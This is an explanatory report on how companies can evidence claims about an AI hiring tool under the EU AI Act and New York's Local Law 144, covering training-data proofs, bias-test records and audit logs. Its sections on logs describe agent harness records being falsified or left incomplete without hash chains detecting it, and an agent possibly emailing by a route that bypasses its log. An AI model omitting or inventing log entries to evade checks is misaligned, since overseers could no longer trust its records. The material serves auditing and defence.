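| The supplier's public training-data summary | The main sources | Errors, labels and the share of any group |

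Article 53 of the Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to provide the last two items, although suppliers of free and open-source models without systemic risk do not have to give documents to companies that build on those models. The summary follows a template that the Commission published in 2025. Under the template, suppliers list the largest domains from which they collected website data, so a reader might learn that a supplier used a job site, but not how many of the site's CVs came from women.

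A supplier can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission points companies to in the absence of standards. European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models. The supplier's signature is therefore weak support for a claim about a hiring tool's data.

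Whether the available evidence satisfies Article 10 is open to dispute, because the text can be read in two ways. Paragraph 6 limits the duties to test data if the development of a system does not use "techniques involving the training of AI models". A company that only writes prompts for a bought-in model can argue that it trained nothing, so the duties cover only its test data. On a stricter reading, paragraph 1 applies and the supplier's data must also meet the quality criteria, because a language model is a trained model whoever trained it, and a hiring tool built on one depends on that training. The European Commission's summary of the article, which isn't legally binding, applies the requirements to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems". This favours the stricter reading, but the summary doesn't mention bought-in models.

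Both readings cause problems. Under the lenient one, a company could avoid most of its data duties by buying a model instead of training one. The strict one is close to impossible to satisfy, because data must be representative "in view of the intended purpose" and the supplier of a general-purpose model did not collect its text with screening job applicants in mind. Applied literally, the strict reading could keep most such models out of high-risk uses. That is hard to reconcile with Article 53, which is written on the assumption that other companies will build on them.

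Fine-tuning weakens the lenient argument, because the provider has then done some training itself. It might answer that Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet the criteria. But it can't calculate a combined figure when it has no access to by far the largest dataset.

A better practical argument for relying on tests is that the contents of the original training data matter less if the tool treats applicants well on a large and suitable test set. But the test CVs might be in the supplier's data if they were ever online, so the provider should use applications that date from after the model's release and have never been public. Even then, testing reveals only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and knowing what is in the training data can suggest where to look.

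The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority has yet had to choose between the readings. Until one does, the provider would do well to meet the criteria for every dataset it holds, ask the supplier in writing about the rest, and keep the answer. Its claim should distinguish the data it checked from the data it hasn't seen: "We checked the 4,000 applications we used for fine-tuning. We have not seen the data behind the underlying model." Article 13 requires the instructions for customers to include relevant information about the datasets when appropriate, and sentences like these would be a reasonable start.

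### Proving how a model was trained

The CV tool's mismatch was an honest mistake, and comparing two hashes was enough to find it. But a dishonest provider could put a false hash in the run record, and researchers have tried several ways to make this detectable.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) has the trainer save copies of the model at intervals, along with the order of the data and the training settings. A verifier then repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy. The verifier must tolerate small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) exploits this tolerance to forge proofs.

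Storing a thousand copies of a model with 7 billion weights would also take about 14 terabytes, at two bytes per weight and 14 gigabytes per copy. And the verifier needs access to the training data, which in this case are other people's job applications.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a check based on memorization. A model temporarily fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so a verifier can test whether a saved copy of the model shows this effect for the data that the trainer claims to have used. The paper's methods caught all the attacks then known from the earlier work, although a few secretly added examples are much harder to detect than many.

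Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove that it carried out a training calculation correctly on committed data without revealing the data. This would suit confidential CVs, but the proofs take an enormous amount of computing. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) demonstrated one for a network with about 10 million weights, which is very small for a language model. Producing the proof took minutes for every training step. At ten minutes a step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 69 days.

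Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program ran on which data. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) used this to run safety tests on a language model so that neither the model's owner nor the auditor had to show the other its files. The prototype attested only tests of a finished model, but a training run could produce a similar statement linking the data hash to the model hash.

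The buyer then has to trust the hardware, which may be in the provider's own building. In October 2025 the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from an up-to-date Intel server using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which a dishonest provider would already have to its own servers. An attestation from an independent data centre is therefore stronger evidence than one from the provider's own servers.

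For a small model, an auditor may not need any of this. If the company fine-tuned on a few thousand applications, the auditor can repeat the training run under supervision and compare the result with the model on sale. That would also catch a filter inside the training script, if the auditor reads the script and counts the rows. None of these methods can establish whether the rows were suitable for training. For the CV tool, even a flawless proof would only confirm that the model was trained on version 4, in which 16% of the applications came from women.

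## Showing what a bias test covered and what it found

Only 16% of the fictional CV tool's training applications came from women, which is a reason to worry but doesn't show how the tool treats women. To find out, someone has to run the tool on applications and compare the results by group. Suppose the company does this for release 3.4.1 and finds that 480 of 1,000 men and 84 of 200 women advance, meaning that the tool does not recommend rejecting them.

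If the company describes this as "we tested the tool for bias and it passed", an auditor needs a full record of the test to check that claim.

### What the record must contain

All the entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry for the CV tool | Risk if the record omits it |
|---|---|---|
| System version and threshold | Release 3.4.1; recommends rejection for scores below 60 | The result may belong to another release, or to a cut-off that no customer uses |
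| Population | 1,260 applicants for office jobs at three German employers, July and August 2026 | A hospital may assume that the result covers nurses |
| Groups and source of membership | Women and men, as applicants stated on a form; 60 left it blank | Nobody can judge how reliable the group labels are |
| Metric | Impact ratio for advancing | The company can choose the measure after seeing the results |
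| Acceptance limit and reason | At least 0.80, fixed on 14 September, because US employers commonly use it | The limit may have followed the result |
| Sample sizes | 1,000 men, 200 women | A lucky result looks like a solid one |
| Results | 48% and 42%; ratio 0.875; 95% interval 0.73 to 1.04 | Readers see only "passed" |
| Date and tester | 28 September 2026; the provider's own test team | Readers can't tell whether the test came before the release, or who had a stake in it |
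| Action on failures | No ethnicity data, so the release is on hold | A known gap disappears from view |

The weakest entry is the reason for the limit. A US convention is a poor guide to what a German employer should accept, and EU discrimination law sets no such number. A better reason would be based on the harm, such as how many suitable women the company is prepared to see rejected.

The contents list of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) lists acceptance criteria under the first stage of a system's life, before design. Tests of the data and the running system come later, followed by re-evaluation, including after changes in the outside world. CEN and CENELEC adopted the document as a technical specification, which creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

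The record should also list every bias test the team ran on the release. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model that gives the most favorable results. Otherwise, a team could try five sets of applications, report only the best result, and still fill in every row of the table truthfully.

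### Selection rates and error rates

The women's impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.875. The four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, treats a ratio below 0.80 as general evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

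The ratio depends on which outcome the tester counts as favourable, as it did in the credit-scoring test described earlier. If 98% of men and 90% of women advanced, the ratio would be 0.92, close to parity, even though the tool would be rejecting women five times as often as men.

A selection rate also takes no account of who deserved to advance. Error-rate measures do. They compare, for example, the share of suitable applicants in each group whom the tool wrongly rejects. Suppose that experienced recruiters had judged every applicant in the test without seeing the tool's recommendation:

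| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Suitable | 500 | 120 |
| Suitable but rejected | 50 (10% of the suitable) | 42 (35% of the suitable) |
| Unsuitable but advanced | 30 (6% of the unsuitable) | 6 (7.5% of the unsuitable) |
| Total advanced | 480 (48%) | 84 (42%) |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule but rejects suitable women at more than three times the rate of suitable men. The impact ratio does not reflect this because a larger share of the women were suitable, so women should have advanced at a higher rate than men.

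A tool can also fail the four-fifths rule when its error rates are the same for both groups. Suppose that the tool advances 90% of suitable and 6% of unsuitable applicants in each group, but that 50% of the men and only 30% of the women are suitable. The selection rates are then 48% for men and 31.2% for women, and their ratio is 0.65, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Calculating error rates requires trustworthy judgments of who was suitable, which are hard to get. If the company uses past hiring decisions as those judgments, it measures how well the tool agrees with people who may have been prejudiced. It also rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Impact ratios require only counts, so they are easier to audit. For a hiring tool, it is best to report both and explain where the suitability judgments came from.

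### How much a ratio of 0.875 proves

With 200 women in the test, luck plays a considerable part. A common 95% interval for a ratio of two rates is:

ratio × exp(± 1.96 × √((1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)))

Here p is a group's selection rate and n is its size. For the CV tool, the square root is about 0.089, and the interval runs from about 0.73 to 1.04. The measured ratio is above 0.80, but the test can't rule out a true ratio below 0.80, or a true ratio of 1, which would mean equal selection rates. If eight fewer women had advanced, the measured ratio would have been 0.79.

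The verdict therefore depends on whether the decision rule applies to the measured ratio or the true ratio. The evidence supports the claim that the measured ratio is at least 0.80, but there is too little of it to determine whether the true ratio is. To determine that, the company would need a sample of about 3,820 men and 765 women, assuming the same selection rates and the same mix of men and women.

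If a tool fails only when the whole interval lies below 0.80, a company can avoid a failure by testing very few people. With 100 men and 20 women, of whom 48 and 6 advance, the ratio is 0.63, but the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.26, so the tool would not fail. It is safer to require the lower end of the interval to be at least 0.80, and to report "not enough data" when it isn't.

The interval also does not account for the 60 applicants who left the form blank. Gerchick and colleagues use a simple bound that assigns everyone of unknown membership to one group and calculates that group's rate first as if all of them had failed and then as if all had succeeded. For the women, the rates are 84/260 and 144/260, which give ratios from 0.67 to 1.15 if the men's rate stays at 48%.

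The company can do better, because it knows how the tool treated those 60 people even though it doesn't know their sex. If 27 of them advanced, the worst case for women is that all 33 who were rejected were women, which gives a rate of 84/233 and a ratio of 0.75. The record should therefore include both the number of applicants of unknown sex and how many of them advanced.

### Local Law 144 and its sample tables

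New York City has required employers to publish results of this kind since July 2023. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules cover tools that screen people for hiring or promotion. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

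The median is a poor guide if an employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, because two groups could be equally likely to score above it while members of one hardly ever get an interview.

The auditor must report how many people had an unknown sex or race, and may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Audits must use records from real use unless there are too few for a statistically significant audit, in which case test data are acceptable. The employer must post the audit date, the data source, the group sizes, the rates, the ratios and the date it started using the tool. The rules set no pass mark. They also don't require a version number, a threshold or an interval, so a fully compliant summary would lack several rows of the record above.

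The rules include a sample audit that shows why group sizes matter. Its lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

The sample also contains a mistake that an auditor could find by adding up the counts. The race table has 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 advanced, for a ratio of 0.97. The table of combined categories has 205 Hispanic men and 190 Hispanic women, a total of 395, of whom 172 advanced. Those counts give a ratio of 0.84. Every other group's figures agree between the two tables. This sample is only an illustration, but the same check takes a few minutes on a real audit.

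### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students look for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In October and November 2023, the students searched 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

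The rest did not necessarily break the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if the tool's output is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way, and the employer itself judges whether any of these applies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". When the researchers' partner, Consumer Reports, emailed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

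An untested claim of human review could excuse an employer from testing the CV tool for bias. The employer might argue that the tool's recommendation is only one factor because a recruiter reviews every rejection. But if recruiters catch only 35% of planted errors, as in the earlier example, the recommendation probably outweighs the other factors.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, but employers with low ratios had reason not to publish them. The law doesn't penalise a low ratio, while publishing one could help someone bring a discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The 386 ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

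Gerchick and colleagues collected more audits over a longer period, 116 in 44 reports up to November 2024. They found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This figure is a share of audits, while the earlier one is a share of ratios, so the two are compatible. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each, so even a small share of low ratios could have been spread across most of the reports. With that many ratios, some will fall below 0.80 by chance even if the tool is fair.

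Missing data were the larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Under the worst-case assumption about them, 70% of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues could examine might have been below 0.80. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Neither assumption is likely to be exact, but even the milder one leaves many reported passes in doubt.

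Some of the audits had little connection to the tool. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the result would have been much the same for any tool. Missing version numbers made it hard to tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. Some employers also erased the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

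One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. A later section covers the penalties for this kind of advertising.

### Enforcement, and the law in December 2026

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached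 the department.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the posting of results. Timko and Schmidt were writing for DCI, a consultancy that produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample. DCI sells these audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

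Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published lists of employers with posted audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The Comptroller's staff therefore found these problems among companies that had at least published something. The city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

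The law remains in force, and enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert the law firm issued in November, describes a new commissioner with more money and staff and an early interest in algorithmic decision-making. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Fines are still modest, at up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum of $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case could cost an employer much more.

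Federal changes have made the law's sex and race categories less certain. The city took them from a workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC. In July, the EEOC proposed ending that report (EEOC, 2026), and Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commissioners voted 2–1 on 8 December to end it. Lawyers could now argue about whether the city's rules still point to any categories. The city could settle this by listing the categories in its own rules.

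The EEOC is also rescinding the four-fifths rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, an HR news item, reports that this was decided in a second 2–1 vote on the same day, and that it left employers' liability for disparate impact in place. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) had concluded in June that the EEOC's interpretation of that liability was unconstitutional. Before the vote, a National Law Review article said that the EEOC expected the change to take effect in January 2027 and did not expect it to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

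New York City's audits don't depend on the four-fifths rule, because the city's rules contain the formula for the impact ratio and set no limit. A company that justified its acceptance limit only by citing the four-fifths rule will need a better reason.

### The pymetrics audit

Auditors working under Local Law 144 typically can't see the vendor's code or training data. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier audit of pymetrics, which gave researchers at Northeastern University access to its source code. The company used online games to assess job applicants and compare them with an employer's successful staff. It said that it tested its models against the four-fifths rule before employers used them.

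The researchers asked whether the code carried out the fairness test correctly, whether the models used demographic data as an input, and whether someone could defeat the test by accident or on purpose. They also looked at how the company handled missing demographic data. Their findings largely supported the company's account.

The researchers did not examine whether the games predicted how well people would do a job, or how the tool treated older or disabled applicants. They used the four-fifths rule as the standard because pymetrics claimed to meet it. Critics objected that a reader could mistake the audit's result for a finding that the tool was fair. They also objected that pymetrics paid for the audit and that several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The researchers disclosed this arrangement, and a company is unlikely to open its code to outsiders without some say over the terms.

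The audit is good evidence for the narrow claim, because code can show that a company's software calculates a ratio and blocks a model that falls short. An equally careful audit of the CV tool would confirm that it passes at 0.875, but would miss the 42 suitable women it rejected unless someone had asked about error rates.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The CV tool's testing policy requires impact ratios by ethnicity as well as sex. The three German employers never asked applicants about their ethnicity, so the test of release 3.4.1 doesn't meet the policy, even if the result for women is good.

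EU data-protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added to the AI Act, lets the provider of a high-risk system use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It sets six conditions, listed below from Osborne Clarke's text with a practical suggestion for each.

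| Condition | Evidence a provider could keep |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job | Results of an attempt with such data, and where it fell short |
| Technical limits on reuse, strong security and pseudonymisation | Settings of the test database |
| Access only for authorised people with a duty of confidentiality | Access log and the list of authorised staff |
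| No other party receives or accesses the data | Export settings and transfer log |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Deletion record with the date |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | A dated entry in the processing records |

Two of these conditions make it harder to keep good evidence. Once the provider deletes the data, nobody can rerun the test, so the provider should keep the counts for each group, the code and the results, and have any checks done before deletion. The ban on access by other parties is harder to work around because, read literally, it keeps an outside auditor from seeing the records. A contractor who works only on the provider's instructions may not count as another party, but the article is unclear on this. The auditor could instead write the test, watch the provider's staff run it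 and take away only the totals.

The earlier version of this rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. That helps with the CV tool, because the employers are the ones in contact with the applicants. The article does not require this wider group to look for bias.

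A company might prefer to guess group membership from names rather than ask an awkward question. But a guess about someone's ethnicity is probably still sensitive data, and wrong guesses hide differences between groups. Suppose the CV tool's testers had guessed sex from first names and got one in ten wrong in each group. The group labelled women would then contain 180 women and 100 men, and the ratio would rise from 0.875 to about 0.92 with no change in the tool. The record should state how often the guesses are wrong, measured on a sample of people whose group membership the company knows.

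### Who should decide how much bias is too much

None of this establishes what limit the company should set. The draft standard prEN 18283, CEN/CENELEC's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, is supposed to help. According to its abstract, it covers how to assess and treat bias in data and models, including bias that results from design choices and any bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the requirements follow the same approach, the CV company could specify that it objects only to ratios below 0.80 between men and women, and then show that it found none. The draft may still change.

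Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, raise doubts about whether standards bodies have the ability or the legitimacy to decide how much unequal treatment to accept. That is a political and legal question, and these bodies' expertise is mainly technical. Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma that some commentators see. The bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to decide on their own, but they may never reach agreement among everyone affected, because the parties' interests differ and the methods are unsettled. The resulting standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it has to cover. In January 2025 the European Commission told the bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights. Davis and Schmidt welcome this but don't think it solves the problem.

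They see clear benefits in standards, including legal certainty for providers, and don't call for taking the task away from the standards bodies. They say it is easier to criticise the lawmakers' choice than to find an alternative within the Act. Without a standard, a small provider has to devise its own method and may choose one that suits it.

Part of this work seems suitable for a standards committee. It could require group sizes, intervals, a count of unknowns and a limit fixed in advance, without deciding what the limit should be. The choice of metric is less neutral, since the CV tool passes on its impact ratio but looks bad on its error rates. Prescribing only the impact ratio would settle the dispute over the tool in the company's favour, while requiring both measures would leave the judgment to authorities and courts.

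The presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard doesn't extend to national equality law, so a woman whom the tool rejected could still sue for discrimination. If she obtained the test record, the finding that the tool wrongly rejected 35% of suitable women would be useful evidence for her. A company that foresees this may decide not to measure error rates, much as some New York employers appear to have decided not to publish their audits.

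## Deciding how far logs can be trusted

Most of the records supporting the promises about the fictional CV tool are logs, and the company's own software writes nearly all of them. A company that would rather not measure its error rates might also prefer a log without unfavorable entries, and an honest company can lose entries through a bug. An auditor therefore has to work out which conclusions a log can support.

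### Who must keep the logs, and for how long

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help providers monitor the system after sale and deployers monitor it in use.

Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of the deployer. The duty covers only the logs under each party's control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, sets a different rule. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

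These duties cover only logs that the AI system itself generates. In the CV tool example, the employer's mail log could show that a rejection went out unreviewed, but it comes from a different system, so the employer could delete it after a week without breaching either article.

Six months is also short for an audit. If the company deletes its logs after six months, an auditor who arrives in January 2029 to check all of 2028 will find nothing from before July, so the claim cannot be verified or refuted from the logs for half the year. It would be better to keep logs for the months the claim covers plus the time needed for an audit and any dispute. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but data-protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data without a reason, so a company that wants to keep logs for longer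 should write down why.

### What the draft standards cover

Two unfinished standards add detail to Article 12. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO/IEC 24970 contains the international technical requirements, while the European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to them and adds the annex that maps the standard to the Act. The presumption of conformity would come through the European standard, once the Official Journal cites it.

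The contents list of the European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging* (May 2026), has headings for choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, storing and protecting the logs, and privacy. The contents list of the international draft, in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), includes logging triggers such as software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, model drift and human oversight. It also has a heading for detecting faults in the logging component. Neither list has a heading for a second record kept by another system.

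VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the international draft and lists time stamps, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user identifiers among the information to log. A cautious provider might read the privacy condition as a reason to leave out the recruiter's identity, which would make the promise of review impossible to check.

ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final ballot stage on 28 August 2026, and the European draft was still "Under Approval" on 29 September, as Zhao and colleagues note. A final ISO ballot normally takes eight weeks, so publication could come at any time. Neither standard appeared to have been published by early December, but online catalogues can be out of date. A provider should check with its national standards body before relying on either draft.

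### Four properties of a good log

Tampering is only one of four things that can go wrong with a log, so a "tamper-proof" log isn't necessarily trustworthy, though people often treat it that way. The examples in the table are invented.

| Property | How the CV tool's review log could lack it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the log records the right events and fields | It has no field for the recruiter's identity | The logging settings, compared with the claim |
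| Truth: the entries match what happened | It names a recruiter who was on holiday while a colleague used her account | Another system's record of the same event |
| Integrity: nobody changed the entries afterwards | An administrator moves a review from after the email to before it | Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints |
| Completeness: no event is missing | An overnight batch sends rejections without writing entries | A log from a system that every rejection must pass through |

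A log can be incomplete even if nobody has been dishonest. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and usually also record what the agents did. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call (a request to run a command or use another program) per reply. When the model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar kind of rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs in one set. The remaining entries were all true, and a reader had no way to notice the gaps.

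### How hash chains and signatures work

A hash chain uses the short codes from the section on training data to link log entries together. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a simple version:

1. The software hashes the first entry together with a fixed starting word and stores the resulting code with the entry.
2. It hashes the second entry together with the first entry's code, stores the result, and continues in the same way.
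3. To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation from the start and compares each result with the stored code.

If an administrator changes the time of a review in a log entry, the entry no longer matches its code. If she recalculates that code, the next entry no longer matches its code, which depended on the old one. But if she also recalculates every later code, the whole chain is valid again.

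Digital signatures make it harder to rewrite a chain of log entries undetected. The software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Somebody who breaks into the database without the secret key can't sign a rewritten chain, but the company can because it holds the key.

To guard against tampering by the company itself, an outsider needs to hold a checkpoint, a dated copy of the latest code and the number of entries. Any later change to the entries it covers will produce a mismatch. If the outsider receives a checkpoint every midnight, the company can still rewrite today's entries undetected until midnight, but not yesterday's. The checkpoint also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which the chain alone can't do because a shortened chain is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms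 that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor has another way of knowing where the log should end.

Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints do not ensure that a log is complete. If an overnight batch job sends 30 rejections without logging them, there are no entries to hash or sign. The auditor will still find a valid chain, valid signatures and a matching checkpoint, even though 30 events are missing.

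Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness's record and made the harness falsify that record while it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, so it detected neither the omissions nor the false entries.

### An email agent in five evidence states

Zhao and colleagues work through these problems with an invented teaching example, in which an agent emails documents for a firm. They did not run an agent. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version of this claim is limited to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026.

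Under the firm's policy, each of these emails needs a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorization server. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes one log, the authorization server records grants in a second, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records deliveries in a third.

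In the first state, the auditor has only the settings. They include an approval step but let the agent email any address, although its task involves one outside lawyer. The settings help the auditor assess the risk, but they don't show which emails the agent sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.

The second state adds records of one email. The authorization server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment hash match in all three logs, and the gateway calculated its hash independently. This email complied with the policy. The auditor would have to match all the other March deliveries in the same way to support the claim for that month.

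The third state concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under the user's account, but the authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant. The policy requires a grant, so this one email contradicts the March claim. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the auditor knows only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation. Zhao and colleagues also cite a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

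In the fourth state, the agent's log records no grant for an email and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The verdict on this email is undecidable, as with the wiped review log in the earlier example.

In the last state, the agent's log has a hash chain and a signature, and both verify. The log lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. As with the press email, no grant matches the fourth email. The agent's own log entry identified it as the sender of the press email, but no record identifies who sent this one. The verdict is therefore undecidable, because nobody knows whether the email falls within a claim about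 the agent. If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each email, and the fourth came from the agent, a complete grant log would have been enough to contradict the claim.

### Why a self-written log can't prove that it is complete

The proof behind these verdicts uses the reasoning described earlier for the recruiter reviews. If the agent leaves an unapproved email out of its log, an auditor who reads only that log can't rule out that the email was sent. Adding a signature or an outside checkpoint doesn't help, because omitting the email changes none of the entries they protect.

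The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent records them, its log would look the same in a month when nobody approved anything. Zhao and colleagues conclude that supporting the claim requires evidence that every action was recorded, an independent record of approval that covers the exact action, and a completeness check separate from the integrity check. These conditions are necessary but may not be enough, since an email could still be sent by a route that bypasses the gateway.

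The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The audited party may omit actions from its log, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- The independent systems are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them.
- An approval recorded for a signed-in account comes from the account's owner.
- A verdict counts as sound only if it is right in every history that fits the records.

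The assumption that an agent cannot log invented actions is unrealistic, as the falsified sentences in Dai and colleagues' test suggest. Dropping it would not make a self-written log more trustworthy, because an agent that can invent entries as well as omit them gives the auditor more possible histories to rule out.

Independence is harder to satisfy. In the email case, different teams run the three systems, but they all work for the same firm. That separation may be enough for the firm's internal auditor, but a customer who suspects management would want at least one record from outside the firm. The assumption about accounts would be false if recruiters shared passwords, and those who cover for each other might well do so.

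The proof's assumption that auditors need certainty is the easiest to challenge, because they don't usually work to that standard. An auditor could read the code, find that the tool has only one route for sending email, test that this route always writes a log entry, and reasonably conclude that the log is unlikely to omit any emails. The proof rules out treating the log as sufficient on its own, but this auditor also has evidence from the code and the tests.

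### Matching a second record in both directions

For the CV tool, the employer's mail log is the obvious second record. Suppose it shows 6,120 rejection emails for one month, while the review log shows 6,112 reviews that ended in rejection. The totals differ by eight, but matching by application number finds 6,105 pairs, which leaves 15 emails without a review and seven reviews without an email.

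By looking up each emailed rejection in the review log, the auditor finds the 15 that may have gone out unreviewed. Looking up each review in the mail log finds the seven that may never have happened, or whose emails are still waiting or left by another route. Comparing the totals would have shown only a difference of eight. The auditor then has to look at each case, because some of the 15 may be second copies of the same email. Both logs need to contain the application number, because an email address isn't enough to match the entries if one person applied for two jobs.

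Dai and colleagues provide the best evidence that this kind of matching works. They placed a logging program between the harness and the model, recorded which processes ran and which files changed, and compared this record with the harness's own. In the test where they fixed all their rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

The comparison did less well in an earlier test, where it caught 109 of 115 alterations in five record formats but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, even with the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sends the final tool output of a run back to the model, so the log of messages had no copy to match. The researchers had named an exception for this in only one record format. After they extended it to two more and applied their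 full list of exceptions, the number of false alarms fell to one. A company should expect to make similar adjustments and keep a dated list of its exceptions, because someone could use any of them to hide an alteration.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for matching. The AI reader with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Twenty people also read the records, three to each one, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. The experiments covered coding agents on tasks of up to seven minutes, so the percentages may not apply to hiring software.

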